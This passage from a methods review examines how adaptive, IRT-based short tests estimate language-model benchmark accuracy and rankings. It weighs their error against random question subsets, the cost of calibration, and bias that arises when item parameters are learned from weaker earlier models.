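To evaluate the adaptive test, Li and colleagues calibrated the items on 90% of their leaderboard models and tested the remaining 10% (386 to 521 models per benchmark). They measured error as the difference between a model's ability estimate from the short test and its estimate from the whole bank. On HellaSwag, the average error was 0.157 after 41 adaptively chosen items, compared with 0.240 after 100 random ones. The table shows the results when the test stops at a standard error of 0.1. The last column gives a rough estimate of the error for a random test of the same length, assuming that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

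| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items asked | Error, adaptive | Error, 100 random items | Approximate error, random test of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 0.37 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.15 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 0.19 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.20 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.18 |

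Adaptive selection removes more than half the error on the first three benchmarks, about a fifth on WinoGrande, and about a sixth on GSM8K. An evaluator who could run 249 questions on GSM8K would do better with one of the fixed subsets from metabench, a shortened benchmark. That subset had an error of 0.096.

Li and colleagues summarise their results with an efficiency score that makes the advantage of adaptive testing look larger. The score multiplies a test's error by its length, both relative to a random test of 100 items, and anything below 1 counts as an improvement. But a random test of 25 items has about twice the error and a quarter of the length, so it would score 0.5 and count as an improvement merely because it is shorter. Comparing tests of equal length avoids this problem.

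Some of the error on HellaSwag comes from using EAP for the short test and Warm's method for the whole bank. When Li and colleagues used EAP for both, the HellaSwag error fell from 0.157 to 0.087. On the other benchmarks, the same change raised or lowered the error by 0.02 or less.

Adaptive testing saves few questions when the item bank is small. Li and colleagues tested each MMLU subject separately. In college chemistry (77 items) and computer security (84 items), every model had to answer every question to reach a standard error of 0.1. Relaxing the target to 0.3 shortened the chemistry test to an average of 18 items but raised the error from 0.029 to 0.116.

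The number of questions needed also depends on the model. Hofmann and colleagues tested checkpoints from one training run on HellaSwag and stopped each test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Early checkpoints needed about 20 questions and some from the middle of training needed more than 80, so no single fixed length would have suited them all.

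Zheng and colleagues first tested adaptive selection on 3,600 simulated test-takers, whose true abilities were known and spread evenly over a wide range, using items from the Chinese medical bank. After 50 items, the root-mean-square error of the ability estimates was 0.398 for the adaptive test and 0.506 for a test with randomly chosen items. The adaptive test needed an average of 58 items to reach a standard error of 0.316, about a third fewer than the 89 needed by the random test.

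In the real test, 38 language models each answered all 2,815 items and separately took an adaptive test, which averaged 37 items. The adaptive test reduced average use from about 1.77 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and for which providers charge) to about 30,000, and average time from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes. Most of this saving comes from the test being short, since 37 randomly chosen items would have used about as few tokens and as little time. The simulated comparison of 58 items with 89 is therefore a better guide to the value of adaptive selection.

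The strongest models needed the longest tests. OpenAI's o1 answered 73 questions, while several models of middling ability answered 23. The hardest item in the bank has a difficulty of 1.44, and o1's ability on the full bank was 2.25, so it had a better than even chance on every question. It got 90% of the adaptive test right, almost the same share as on the full bank.

### Ranking models

Balkır and colleagues built a ranking test for the many evaluators who want to know only which model is better. It also handles tasks with graded answers, such as summaries and translations, where a scoring program or another language model gives each answer a mark between 0 and 1. The expected mark μ follows the same curve as the probability of a right answer in the Rasch model. Actual marks vary around μ with variance kμ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy that type of mark is. The test selects items using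 the information μ(1 − μ)/k, so it tends to choose items with an expected mark near 0.5.

The experiment used 21 models and nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. In each round, Balkır and colleagues held out four models, calibrated the items on the other 17 and tried to recover the order of the four from about 20 items each. They measured agreement with the full ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. With four models, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers it from 1 to 0.67. The adaptive test averaged 0.75, compared with 0.62 for random sampling with the same number of items, and did better on seven of the nine combinations.

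Balkır and colleagues also tried a simpler method, giving every model the same short list of questions that had best separated the calibration models. This fixed list averaged 0.71, close to the adaptive test. The two methods were each best on four combinations, and random sampling was best on one. On Turkish-to-English translation, scored by overlap with a reference translation, the fixed list reached 0.933 and the adaptive test 0.760.

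The adaptive test gives a level of confidence for each pair of models, while the fixed list gives only a ranking. When the test rated one model better than another with 95% confidence, it was right 99% of the time. However, it reached that confidence for only about half of the pairs and counted the rest as ties, while 26% were ties in the full data. It often reached its limit of about 20 items per model before it could separate two models. Balkır and colleagues estimate that without the limit it would have used between 30 and 100 items per model.

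The rankings remained accurate even though the response model often predicted the variance of the marks poorly. In six of the nine combinations, the formula kμ(1 − μ) predicted the observed variance worse than a single constant would have. One of these six also had the best rankings of all, with a τ of 0.957, so the model evidently doesn't need to predict the variance well to produce accurate rankings.

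Zheng and colleagues report that their adaptive test ranked 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. This is hard to accept because many of the models are so close in ability. On the full bank, 20 of the 37 neighbouring pairs differ by 0.05 or less, and o1 leads the next model by only 0.01. The root-mean-square difference between the adaptive and full-bank scores is 0.15. Differences that large should have reordered many neighbouring pairs, but the published table shows no changes in order. The correlation of 0.988 between the two sets of scores comes from the same table, so it also deserves some caution until the identical rankings are explained.

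### Predicting results on other tasks

A developer who runs a benchmark usually wants to know how the model will do on other work. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) measured success by how well they could predict this. Their dataset, WILD, contains the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They repeatedly split the models into 55 for calibration and 10 for testing, asked each test model a few questions from some of the tasks, and predicted its accuracy on other tasks.

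One adaptive test uses a response model that gives each language model one general ability, which affects every question, and several narrower ones. The test then selects the question expected to most improve its predictions for the target tasks. After 16 questions, its predictions of accuracy on 112 held-out tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 questions, the average error was still between 5 and 6 points, an improvement of less than 2 points from eight times as many questions. Part of the remaining error is probably unavoidable. If the true accuracy on each task comes from 128 questions, chance alone could account for an average error of up to about 3.5 points.

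The held-out tasks were new only to the models under test. The 55 calibration models had already answered all of them, so Krumdick and colleagues knew the item parameters in advance. The result therefore shows that a short test can fill in a new model's missing scores on established benchmarks, but not that it can predict performance on a benchmark that no model has taken. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, although a preliminary check suggested that the findings extend to them.

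Krumdick and colleagues also question the habit of measuring cost by the number of questions. A question about faulty tables from one of their benchmarks costs 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as an MMLU question about world religions. When they divided each question's expected benefit by the average number of tokens it used, the number of tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points fell from 141,000 to 22,000.

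Zheng and colleagues compared their adaptive medical scores with scores on 141 open-ended questions drawn from health records and clinical scenarios. Two language models marked the answers of the 34 models that were still available, and the adaptive scores correlated at 0.83 with each marker's scores. This is good evidence that the multiple-choice test measures something relevant to medical knowledge, but weaker evidence for adaptive selection, because Zheng and colleagues do not report the corresponding correlation for the full-bank scores.

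### The cost of calibration

The savings described so far don't count the work of estimating the item parameters. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on 17 models at four temperature settings (temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers), which took 68 complete runs of each dataset. They calculate that the savings make up for these runs after about 70 further evaluations. Using fewer calibration models or temperature settings would lower this number, but they did not test how many could be removed before the rankings got worse.

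Seventy evaluations is a small number for a public leaderboard with thousands of entries. A developer testing every checkpoint of a training run could also reach that number quickly, and so could a company that repeatedly runs the same agent on the same tasks, as in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*. For a laboratory that wants to compare five models once on a new benchmark, calibration would take far more testing than it saved.

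To reduce the work of calibrating new questions, Truong and colleagues train a model to predict a question's difficulty from its text, so the question can enter the bank before a large group of language models has answered it. They call the method amortised because the work of learning to predict difficulty is spread over all later questions. The ability estimate then relies on predicted difficulties, which adds another source of error.

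### What agreement with the full test can show

Most of these experiments replay stored answers. The researcher first collects each model's answer to every question. When the adaptive test selects a question, the program looks up the stored answer instead of asking the model again. Comparing many methods this way takes little computation, and because they all use the same answers, any difference between them must come from the selection or the scoring. The studies differ in what they compare the short test with.

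| Study | Models tested | Answers in the adaptive test | Compared with | Does the comparison use the same item parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Checkpoints from 6 training runs | Stored | Rank by accuracy on a related benchmark | No |
| Li and colleagues | 386 to 521 per benchmark | Stored | Ability on the whole bank | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | 38 | New | Ability on the whole bank | Yes |
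| Balkır and colleagues | 20, four at a time | Stored | Ranking by scores on all items | No |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65, ten at a time | Stored | Accuracy on held-out tasks | No |

Replaying stored answers leaves out some of the variation in a real test. A model might get a certain question right on only half of its attempts, but replay uses the same stored answer in both the short test and the full test, so the luck of that attempt cannot make the two disagree. Replay also cannot measure the effect of a provider updating the model halfway through, or of earlier questions staying in the prompt and affecting later answers. Zheng and colleagues did run a separate adaptive test, but they set the temperature to zero, which makes a model tend to repeat its earlier answers.

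A more serious limitation arises when the short test and the full test use the same item parameters. For example, a bank might have 100 maths questions and 100 history questions, all of difficulty 0. The maths questions separated strong calibration models from weak ones much better, so they have a discrimination of 2 and the history questions have 0.5. A new model then gets 80% of the maths questions right but only 40% of the history questions.

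Near difficulty 0, a maths question gives about 16 times as much information as a history question, so a 40-item adaptive test uses only maths questions. If the language model gets 80% of them right, its maximum likelihood ability estimate is 0.69, with a standard error of 0.20. The estimate from all 200 questions is 0.57, because IRT scoring gives each maths answer four times the weight of a history answer. The two estimates agree to within the standard error, so the short test does well by the standard of Li and colleagues. However, the response model predicts that a language model of ability 0.57 will get 66% of the bank right, and this language model gets 60%. Both tests largely miss its weakness in history because they give more weight to maths.

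Agreement of this kind therefore shows that the adaptive test obtains the full-bank ability estimate efficiently, but not that the estimate is right. The comparisons with raw scores are a better check, because a fault in the item parameters would show up as a wrong ranking or prediction. Even these comparisons assume that the benchmarks are valid. Balkır and colleagues say that they aim to reproduce the full benchmark's ranking, and that whether the benchmark measures a real capability is a separate question.

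The same weakness matters for safety. Zheng and colleagues warn that a language model can succeed on complex medical questions and still lack basic knowledge that patient safety depends on. An adaptive test is badly suited to finding such gaps, because a model that looks strong stops getting easy questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a set of basic safety questions that every model must pass, and they do not regard a high score as clearance for clinical use.

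Hofmann and colleagues found a case in which an IRT score concealed a weakness. They first tried to place all six benchmarks on a single ability scale. One of their models, Amber, gives less truthful answers to TruthfulQA as its training proceeds, but its estimated ability on the common scale rose because the calibration had given most weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend. They could see the problem because they knew that Amber's raw TruthfulQA results had fallen, and they went back to a separate scale for each benchmark. If they had only compared a short test with a long one on the common scale, both would probably have shown Amber improving.

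## Why scores may depend on the models tested before

On the common scale that Hofmann and colleagues first tried, Amber's estimated ability rose while its answers became less truthful. The item parameters caused this, not the choice of questions. These parameters are estimates about the questions, learned from whichever models happened to take the benchmark earlier, and they determine both which items the evaluator asks and how much each answer counts. Although the selection terms provably cancel, the second effect remains because the item parameters also appear in the answer terms, which stay in the score. A longer test dilutes a scoring prior, which enters the calculation only once, but it does not dilute the effect of the item parameters, because each new answer is scored with its own.

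### How earlier models set the weight of an answer

In the two-parameter model, the maximum likelihood estimate is the ability θ at which

Σ a·u = Σ a·P(θ)

where both sums run over the items asked. The left side adds up the discriminations of the items that the model got right. The right side is the total to expect from a model of ability θ, which also depends on the items' difficulties. An item gets a high discrimination if strong calibration models answered it correctly much more often than weak ones did. The weight of an answer therefore reflects a pattern among earlier models, and a new model may not share it.

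The bank in the earlier example has 100 maths questions with discrimination 2 and 100 history questions with discrimination 0.5, all of difficulty 0. A model that gets 80% of the maths and 40% of the history right has an estimated ability of 0.57. A second model that gets 40% of the maths and 80% of the history right has an estimate of −0.05, although both models get 60% of the bank right. If the calibration models had differed mostly in history instead, the discriminations would be reversed, and the same answers would give the first model an estimate of −0.05 and the second 0.57.

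These weights help as long as the pattern holds. For instance, adaptive tests rarely pick mislabelled questions because of them. The objection is serious only if new models often don't fit the pattern, and the best evidence on that comes from short benchmarks that aren't adaptive.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways to estimate a model's accuracy on a full benchmark from a few of its answers. They used 19 benchmarks, including the image-recognition test ImageNet, each with complete answers from at least 84 models. Every method could use the calibration models' answers to all the questions, but only 50 answers from each new model.

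One experiment used a random 75% of the models for calibration and the rest for testing. The share of correct answers on 50 random questions differed from full-benchmark accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average. Most methods did better. One of the best simply asks random questions and fits a regression that predicts full-benchmark accuracy from the answers. Its error was 2.9 points, lower than that of most methods that choose their questions carefully. Trying 10,000 random sets of questions and keeping the best one lowered the error only to 2.7. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also found a small gain from careful selection on TruthfulQA. Averaged over subsets of 2% to 50% of the questions, the error was 3.9 points for random questions and 3.3 for tinyBenchmarks.

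Zhang and colleagues also say that no method beats the plain average once that average gets twice as many questions. But in their own table, the plain average was off by 3.3 points with 100 random questions, which is worse than the regression with 50.

They then calibrated on the weakest half of the models and tested on the best 30%, as a developer does when evaluating a model better than all its predecessors. The regression's error rose from 2.9 points to 13.6, while the plain average's error stayed at 4.6. With 200 questions, the regression was still off by 11.1 points and the plain average by only 2.0.

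Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) repeated this test in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, using seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 30 calibration models and 10% of the questions. Their method, mRMR, picks questions whose results predict the total score well and overlap little with one another, then fits a curved regression. The table gives average errors in percentage points. The two studies asked different numbers of questions and averaged their benchmarks differently, so errors can be compared fairly only within each study.

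| Method | Zhang and colleagues, similar models | Zhang and colleagues, stronger models | Bowyer and colleagues, similar models | Bowyer and colleagues, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Random questions, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | – | – |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| mRMR, curved regression | – | – | 1.5 | 10.5 |
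| P-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | – | – |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Augmented weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Only augmented weighting, which uses the observed answers to correct its predictions, beat the plain average on stronger models in both studies, but in Bowyer and colleagues' test the difference was within the margin of error. The regressions also became worse at ranking the models. For mRMR, Kendall's τ between the predicted and true orders fell from 0.84 to 0.51, while for random questions it fell only from 0.77 to 0.76.

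The regressions fail because they learn what a pattern of answers implied among weaker models, and because a penalty on large weights keeps their predictions close to those models' scores. Bowyer and colleagues saw the same effect even on models similar to those used for calibration, where their method tended to score the best ones too low. They advise against using the method's question sets for models much better or worse than the calibration models.

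Drawing the calibration models from the weakest 70% instead of the weakest half reduced mRMR's error from 10.5 points to 7.6. That is still more than twice the error of the plain average, even though the calibration pool now extended up to the weakest model tested.

### What carries over to an adaptive test

Each method in the two studies gives every new model the same set of questions instead of adapting the selection, so neither study directly measures how well an adaptive test would work on stronger models.

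P-IRT and gp-IRT, both from tinyBenchmarks, are the methods most similar to an adaptive test because they use the same kind of item parameters. P-IRT estimates a model's ability from the short test and fills in the predicted chance of a right answer for every question left out. gp-IRT averages this prediction with a weighted share of right answers. Both worked far better than the regressions on stronger models. As Hofmann and colleagues point out, an ability estimate can exceed that of every calibration model, so the formula does not tie a strong new model to the scores of weak old ones.

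Even so, both IRT methods lost their advantage over random questions, and P-IRT's relative position got worse as the test got longer:

| Questions asked | Plain average, stronger models | P-IRT, stronger models | Change in error from using P-IRT, stronger models | Change in error from using P-IRT, similar models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.6 | 5.1 | +16% | −25% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 3.7 | +17% | −33% |
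| 200 | 2.0 | 3.0 | +40% | −36% |

(The percentages are averages over the 19 benchmarks, so they differ slightly from percentages calculated from the error columns.) Sampling error shrinks as a test gets longer, but errors in the item parameters do not, so by this evidence they make up a larger share of the total error after 400 questions than after 40.

An adaptive test might do better than P-IRT here because it would give stronger models harder questions, but it might do worse because it concentrates on the items whose parameters are least reliable.

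### Questions that no calibration model could answer

On some questions, every calibration model scores zero. By the formula that Balkır and colleagues use, log((1 − p)/p), the difficulty of these questions is infinite. A calibration with prior distributions gives them a finite difficulty, but it comes largely from the prior and is the same for all of them, because their records are identical. A question that the next model will solve easily therefore has the same parameters as one with a wrong answer key. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge the problem. If an evaluator used their test on a model better than all 102 of their calibration models, the test would quickly move to these questions and could not distinguish between them by their parameters.

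The effect on the score can be large. Suppose a Rasch bank has 20 items that no calibration model solved. Ten have a true difficulty of 3 and ten have a true difficulty of 6, but the bank lists them all at 4. A new model has an ability of 4.5. If the evaluator uses the ten easier items, the model gets about 82% right and its maximum likelihood estimate is about 5.5. If the evaluator uses the ten harder items, the model gets about 18% right and the estimate is about 2.5. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.82, and the bank gives the evaluator no reason to prefer either set.

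Li and colleagues avoid this by discarding items with almost no variation in the answers, which removes every item that all the models missed. This lowers the test's ceiling, because the discarded items may be the only ones that could separate the next generation of models. Zheng and colleagues found a similar ceiling with o1.

### Models that find different questions hard

A response model with a single ability gives each item the same parameters for every language model. In the Rasch model, this means that the items have the same order of difficulty for every language model. A language model with different training might do well on long arithmetic but poorly on simple questions about everyday life. When two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering the same item correctly, psychometricians call this differential item functioning.

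Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring how much error this dependence causes. They measured a new model's similarity to the calibration models by how often both were right or both were wrong on a question, beyond the agreement their accuracies would produce by chance. Two models with 80% accuracy would agree on 68% of questions by chance, so if they agree on 84%, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and their similarity is 0.5. For nearly every method, predictions were worse for less similar models. The exception was the plain average score on random questions, because it uses no data from other models. The relation is not strong, though. For the regression on random questions, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks, and a correlation of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in error.

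In a different test, Bowyer and colleagues left a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, out of the calibration. The average error of mRMR stayed at 1.5 points, while gp-IRT's rose from 1.8 to 2.1. So testing a model from a new family adds little error, at least among models on the same leaderboard, and testing one much stronger than the calibration models adds much more.

An adaptive test has trouble detecting a model that struggles with different questions than the models tested before it. Such a model misses some items listed as easy and solves some listed as hard. After the opening questions, however, the test mostly selects items of similar listed difficulty, so the responses contain little evidence of this pattern.

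### Items that look more informative than they are

Calibration estimates each item's discrimination with some error, so some estimates are too high by chance and others too low. A test that selects the most informative items will tend to pick those whose discrimination was overestimated. Statisticians call this capitalisation on chance, and Van der Linden and Glas describe it in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing* as a general hazard of choosing the best subset from a large set of candidates.

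Suppose 1,000 items all have a true discrimination of 1 and a difficulty close to the model's ability, and the calibration errors in discrimination have a standard deviation of 0.2. The 20 items with the highest listed discriminations will average about 1.5. By the listed values, these items provide 11 units of Fisher information, which gives a standard error of 0.3, so a test that stops at 0.3 would end at about this point. By the true values, they provide 5 units, which gives a standard error of 0.45, and the test would need 45 items to reach 0.3.

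Inflated discriminations also pull the score towards the difficulty of the questions asked. A model whose ability is one unit above the questions' difficulty gets 73% of them right, but with a listed discrimination of 1.5, the scoring formula places it only 0.67 units above. The first questions have difficulties near the starting estimate, so the starting estimate can affect the score even though the selection terms cancel.

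The risk grows with the size of the item bank, because a larger bank contains more items whose discrimination is overestimated by chance, and it falls as the number of calibration models increases. It is therefore much lower for Li and colleagues, who used more than 3,000 models, than for Hofmann and colleagues, who used 102. Balkır and colleagues used only 17, but their response model has no discrimination parameter, so this particular error cannot arise.

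Van der Linden and Glas propose cross-validation as a remedy. For example, an evaluator could choose items using parameters estimated from one half of the calibration models and score the answers using parameters estimated from the other half. An item that looked good by chance in the first half would then usually get a more ordinary weight in the score. However, each set of parameters would rest on half as many models.

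### Choosing items when their difficulty is uncertain

Another remedy is to take the uncertainty into account when choosing the items. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) does this using the answers of 12 models to 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks. Its response model has four parameters per item, the fourth of which is a ceiling on the chance of a right answer. The method averages each item's Fisher information over the range of difficulties consistent with the data, instead of computing it at the best estimate of the item's difficulty.

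At the ability of the strongest model, 88% of the items had almost no information by the usual calculation, compared with 6.5% after averaging. The usual calculation gives an item almost no information if its estimated difficulty is far from the model's ability, but the true difficulty may be much closer. Averaging also changed the order of the items. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.28 at an ability a quarter of the way up the 12 models. At three quarters of the way up it was −0.40, so for fairly strong models, items that ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other.

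Mandujano Reyes then used each measure to pick a fixed subset of items and checked how well the subset recovered the ranking of the 12 models on the full set. The table gives Kendall's τ when the models' abilities are re-estimated from the subset. Random items have two values because each comparison had its own random draws.

| Items | Usual information | Averaged information | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|
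| 50 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.87 and 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.89 and 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 and 0.96 |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.97 and 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 and 0.99 |

Averaging helped from 100 items upwards, but random items did better than both measures at every length. Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the full ranking being easy to match, since it comes from the same item parameters as the subset scores. That may explain why random items did so well, but not why the supposedly most informative items did worse. Capitalisation on chance would explain that. With at most 12 answers per item, the estimates of discrimination must be very rough, and selecting for the highest information would mostly pick items whose discrimination was overestimated.

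The study is too small to settle the matter. It held discrimination fixed because the predictions became badly calibrated when both discrimination and difficulty could vary. It therefore leaves out uncertainty about discrimination, which is what worried van der Linden and Glas. It may also overstate the uncertainty in general. It finds a clear difference in ability between only 2 of the 66 pairs of models, yet the standard error from chance alone for an accuracy over 29,309 questions is at most 0.3 percentage points, which should be small enough to separate most pairs.

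### How well old item parameters have held up

The most direct reply to the objection comes from Li and colleagues, who tried their adaptive test on models unlike the calibration models. On ARC, they left out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, which send each piece of text through only some of their internal sub-networks, and calibrated on the other 3,296. In a separate trial they calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. These are the results when the test stops at a standard error of 0.1:

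| Models tested | Error in ability | Error in reconstructed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of models | 0.084 | 3.2 points |
| Mixtral family, left out of calibration | 0.091 | 4.4 points |
| Models released later | 0.126 | 4.4 points |

The error in the ability estimates rose by 8% for the new family and by 50% for the later models. At the loosest stopping rule, a standard error of 0.3, the error was 0.162 for the later models, compared with 0.117 for the random split. Li and colleagues conclude that the calibration transfers reasonably well.

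The ability column makes the adaptive test look better than it is, because the short test and the whole-bank estimate use the same item parameters. Reconstructed accuracy is a better check, and its error rose by more than a third in both trials, to 4.4 points. In the main experiment, the adaptive test on ARC used 89 questions. A plain average over 89 random questions would be off by about 4 points for a model that gets 60% or 70% right. The adaptive test may therefore have lost its advantage over random questions in estimating the accuracy of later models. Li and colleagues do not report results for random questions in these trials, so the comparison is only approximate.

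Later models also aren't always stronger. The leaderboard includes models of every size, and Li and colleagues split them by release date, not by strength. This is an easier test, so their result doesn't conflict with the failures that Zhang and colleagues found.

Hofmann and colleagues reply that evaluators should update the item parameters regularly with the results of new models. Testing organisations already do this for people. *A Shadow-Test Approach to Adaptive Item Calibration* (van der Linden and Jiang, 2020) shows how to place new items in a live adaptive test so that examinees' answers calibrate them without examinees being able to tell which items are new. But thousands of people of every ability take such a test, while new frontier models arrive a few at a time. The first model to surpass the others always gets a score based on old parameters, and that score is often the most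 important. Updating the parameters also changes the scores of models already tested, so the evaluator has to recompute those scores before comparing old models with new ones.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a way to update the calibration during the test. If a model's ability falls outside the range that the calibrated items cover, the procedure searches for new items near the limit of what the model can do. It gives these items to the calibration models and estimates their difficulties together with the new model's ability. This should work well for a model slightly beyond the range. For a much stronger model, the calibration models may answer all the new items wrong, and their answers would show only that the items are hard.

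Hofmann and colleagues replied to Madaan and colleagues that fixed question sets cause the noise in IRT scores, and this holds for metabench as well as tinyBenchmarks. With an average of 143 items, metabench had a total variation of 17.9, while an adaptive test of the same length had 5.5. But a score can rise smoothly from one checkpoint to the next and still give the wrong weight to a skill, as Amber's did. Hofmann and colleagues tested models from new families, but they did not set out to test models stronger than all the calibration models.

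### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody seems to have combined the two designs by calibrating an adaptive test on weak models and then giving it to strong ones. A researcher could do this without running any model again, using the answers Li and colleagues have stored from more than 3,000 models.

The researcher would calibrate on the weakest half of the models and test the best 30%, as Zhang and colleagues did. Each tested model would take three tests of the same length: an adaptive test, a random test with the same IRT scoring, and a random test scored by the share of correct answers. The first two would differ only in question selection, and the last two only in scoring. The researcher should compare the results with accuracy on the full benchmark and the true ranking, not with an ability estimate from the whole item bank.

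Comparing errors at different test lengths would reveal the most. If the adaptive test still had the smallest error at 50, 200 and 500 questions, its dependence on earlier models would matter little. If its error levelled off while the error of a plain average over random questions kept falling, the item parameters would be limiting its accuracy, and adding questions would not help. The researcher could then calibrate again with the strong models included and rescore the same answers. Any change in the scores would come only from the choice of calibration models.

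## Predicting unasked questions and correcting the predictions

Many people who compare language models want to know full-benchmark accuracy, but an adaptive test leaves most of the benchmark's questions unasked. The evaluator has to predict the missing answers from the ability estimate and the item parameters, so if the parameters are wrong, the predictions will be wrong. An evaluator who draws questions at random, with known probabilities, can estimate the prediction errors and correct the score for them.

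### Filling in the missing answers

The usual method is p-IRT, or performance-IRT, which comes from Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*. It adds the observed right answers to the predicted chances P(θ) for all the other questions, calculated at the estimated ability θ. With N items in the bank, the estimated accuracy is

(Σ u + Σ P(θ)) / N

where the first sum runs over the items asked and the second over the rest. Suppose the evaluator asks 20 of 100 questions and the model gets 12 right. If the other 80 have an average predicted chance of 70%, they add 56 expected right answers, and the estimate is 68%.

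In Li and colleagues' test on HellaSwag, the evaluator asks an average of 41 out of 5,600 questions, so more than 99% of the answers behind the reported accuracy are predicted. The 41 observed answers can directly contribute at most 0.7 percentage points to that accuracy. They affect it almost entirely through the ability estimate, which is used to compute the chance of a correct answer to every unasked question.

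Polo and colleagues prove that p-IRT approaches the best possible prediction as the number of questions grows, provided the item parameters are correct and the ability estimate converges. They acknowledge that if the response model is wrong, the bias can be large and does not vanish with a larger sample.

### How accurate the predictions have been

Li and colleagues used p-IRT to reconstruct accuracy from their adaptive tests. The table gives the average error in percentage points for their strictest and loosest stopping rules, which end the test at a standard error of 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. The last column gives the theoretical average error of a plain average over as many random questions as the strictest rule uses. It assumes a model that gets half the bank right, the accuracy at which this error is largest.

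| Benchmark | Strict test | Loose test | 100 random items | Plain average, same length as strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 4.8 (70 items) | 5.0 (32 items) | 4.9 | At most 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 2.3 (48 items) | 2.3 (30 items) | 2.1 | At most 5.5 |
| HellaSwag | 2.0 (41 items) | 2.1 (30 items) | 2.4 | At most 6.2 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 (70 items) | 4.2 (31 items) | 2.6 | At most 4.6 |
| ARC | 3.2 (89 items) | 3.4 (30 items) | 2.9 | At most 4.0 |

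On WinoGrande and TruthfulQA, the adaptive test came within 0.2 points of a test of 100 random items and used 30% and 52% fewer questions, respectively. It did clearly worse on GSM8K.

Li and colleagues appear to have applied p-IRT to the answers in the column for 100 random items as well, so that column may not show the error of a plain average. On WinoGrande, a plain average of 100 random answers would have a mean error of at most 3.8 points. The reported error is 4.9, so the predictions must have added error. On TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, p-IRT probably does much better than a plain average of the same number of answers.

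On WinoGrande, asking 70 questions instead of 32 lowered the error only from 5.0 points to 4.8, whereas the error of a plain average would have fallen by about a third. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from the response model and its parameters.

The choice of response model makes a large difference. When Li and colleagues replaced the three-parameter model with the two-parameter one on ARC, the error in accuracy rose from 3.2 points to 6.8, even though the test grew from 89 items to 135. A plain average over 135 random questions would be off by 3.1 points at most. Yet the error in the ability estimates fell slightly, from 0.084 to 0.076, because the short-test and whole-bank estimates used the same faulty parameters. On WinoGrande the two-parameter model did better, with an error of 3.4 points after 77 items.

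A good fit to the calibration data did not prevent such errors. Li and colleagues' three-parameter model fits GSM8K best of the five benchmarks, according to the fit statistic they report, but the adaptive test did worst on GSM8K relative to 100 random items.

### Mixing predictions with an observed average

Polo and colleagues' mixed method, gp-IRT, is a partial remedy, because it also gives some weight to the score on the questions asked:

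λ × (observed average) + (1 − λ) × (p-IRT estimate)

For randomly chosen questions, the weight is

λ = b² / (σ²/n + b²)

where n is the number of questions, σ² is the variance of a model's answers across questions, and b is the expected bias of p-IRT. Suppose σ² is 0.2 and b is 3 percentage points. With 100 questions, the observed average gets 31% of the weight, and with 400 questions it gets 64%. The formula relies on predictions when there is little data and shifts to the observed answers as their sampling error shrinks.

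To estimate the bias b, Polo and colleagues fit the response model to some of the calibration models and measure its errors on the others. The estimate therefore describes models like those already tested. The response model's predictions could be more biased for a much stronger model, and gp-IRT would then give them too much weight.

With 100 selected questions per benchmark, the method's estimates were within about 2 points of the full score on average. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the error stayed below 4 points for every model except a very weak one. Bowyer and colleagues predicted scores better from the same selected questions by fitting a regression to the answers instead. Madaan and colleagues found that IRT scores are noisy in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), and gp-IRT has the same problem. Its estimates across ten pretraining runs were visibly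 noisier than ordinary scores and rose less steadily.

An adaptive test can't apply this remedy directly, because the observed average in gp-IRT has to come from random or representative questions, and an adaptive test deliberately uses questions that are neither. Li and colleagues therefore use p-IRT alone.

### Letting belief set the odds

Some statisticians use the evaluator's beliefs to choose questions while accepting that those beliefs may be wrong. The evaluator gives every question some chance of selection, and promising questions a higher chance, rather than always taking the question that looks best. Because the evaluator knows these probabilities, they can correct the score for them.

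Write y for the answer that the model would give to an item, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and q for the probability of drawing that item. The true accuracy is (1/N) Σ y. After one draw, the inverse-probability estimate is

y / (N·q)

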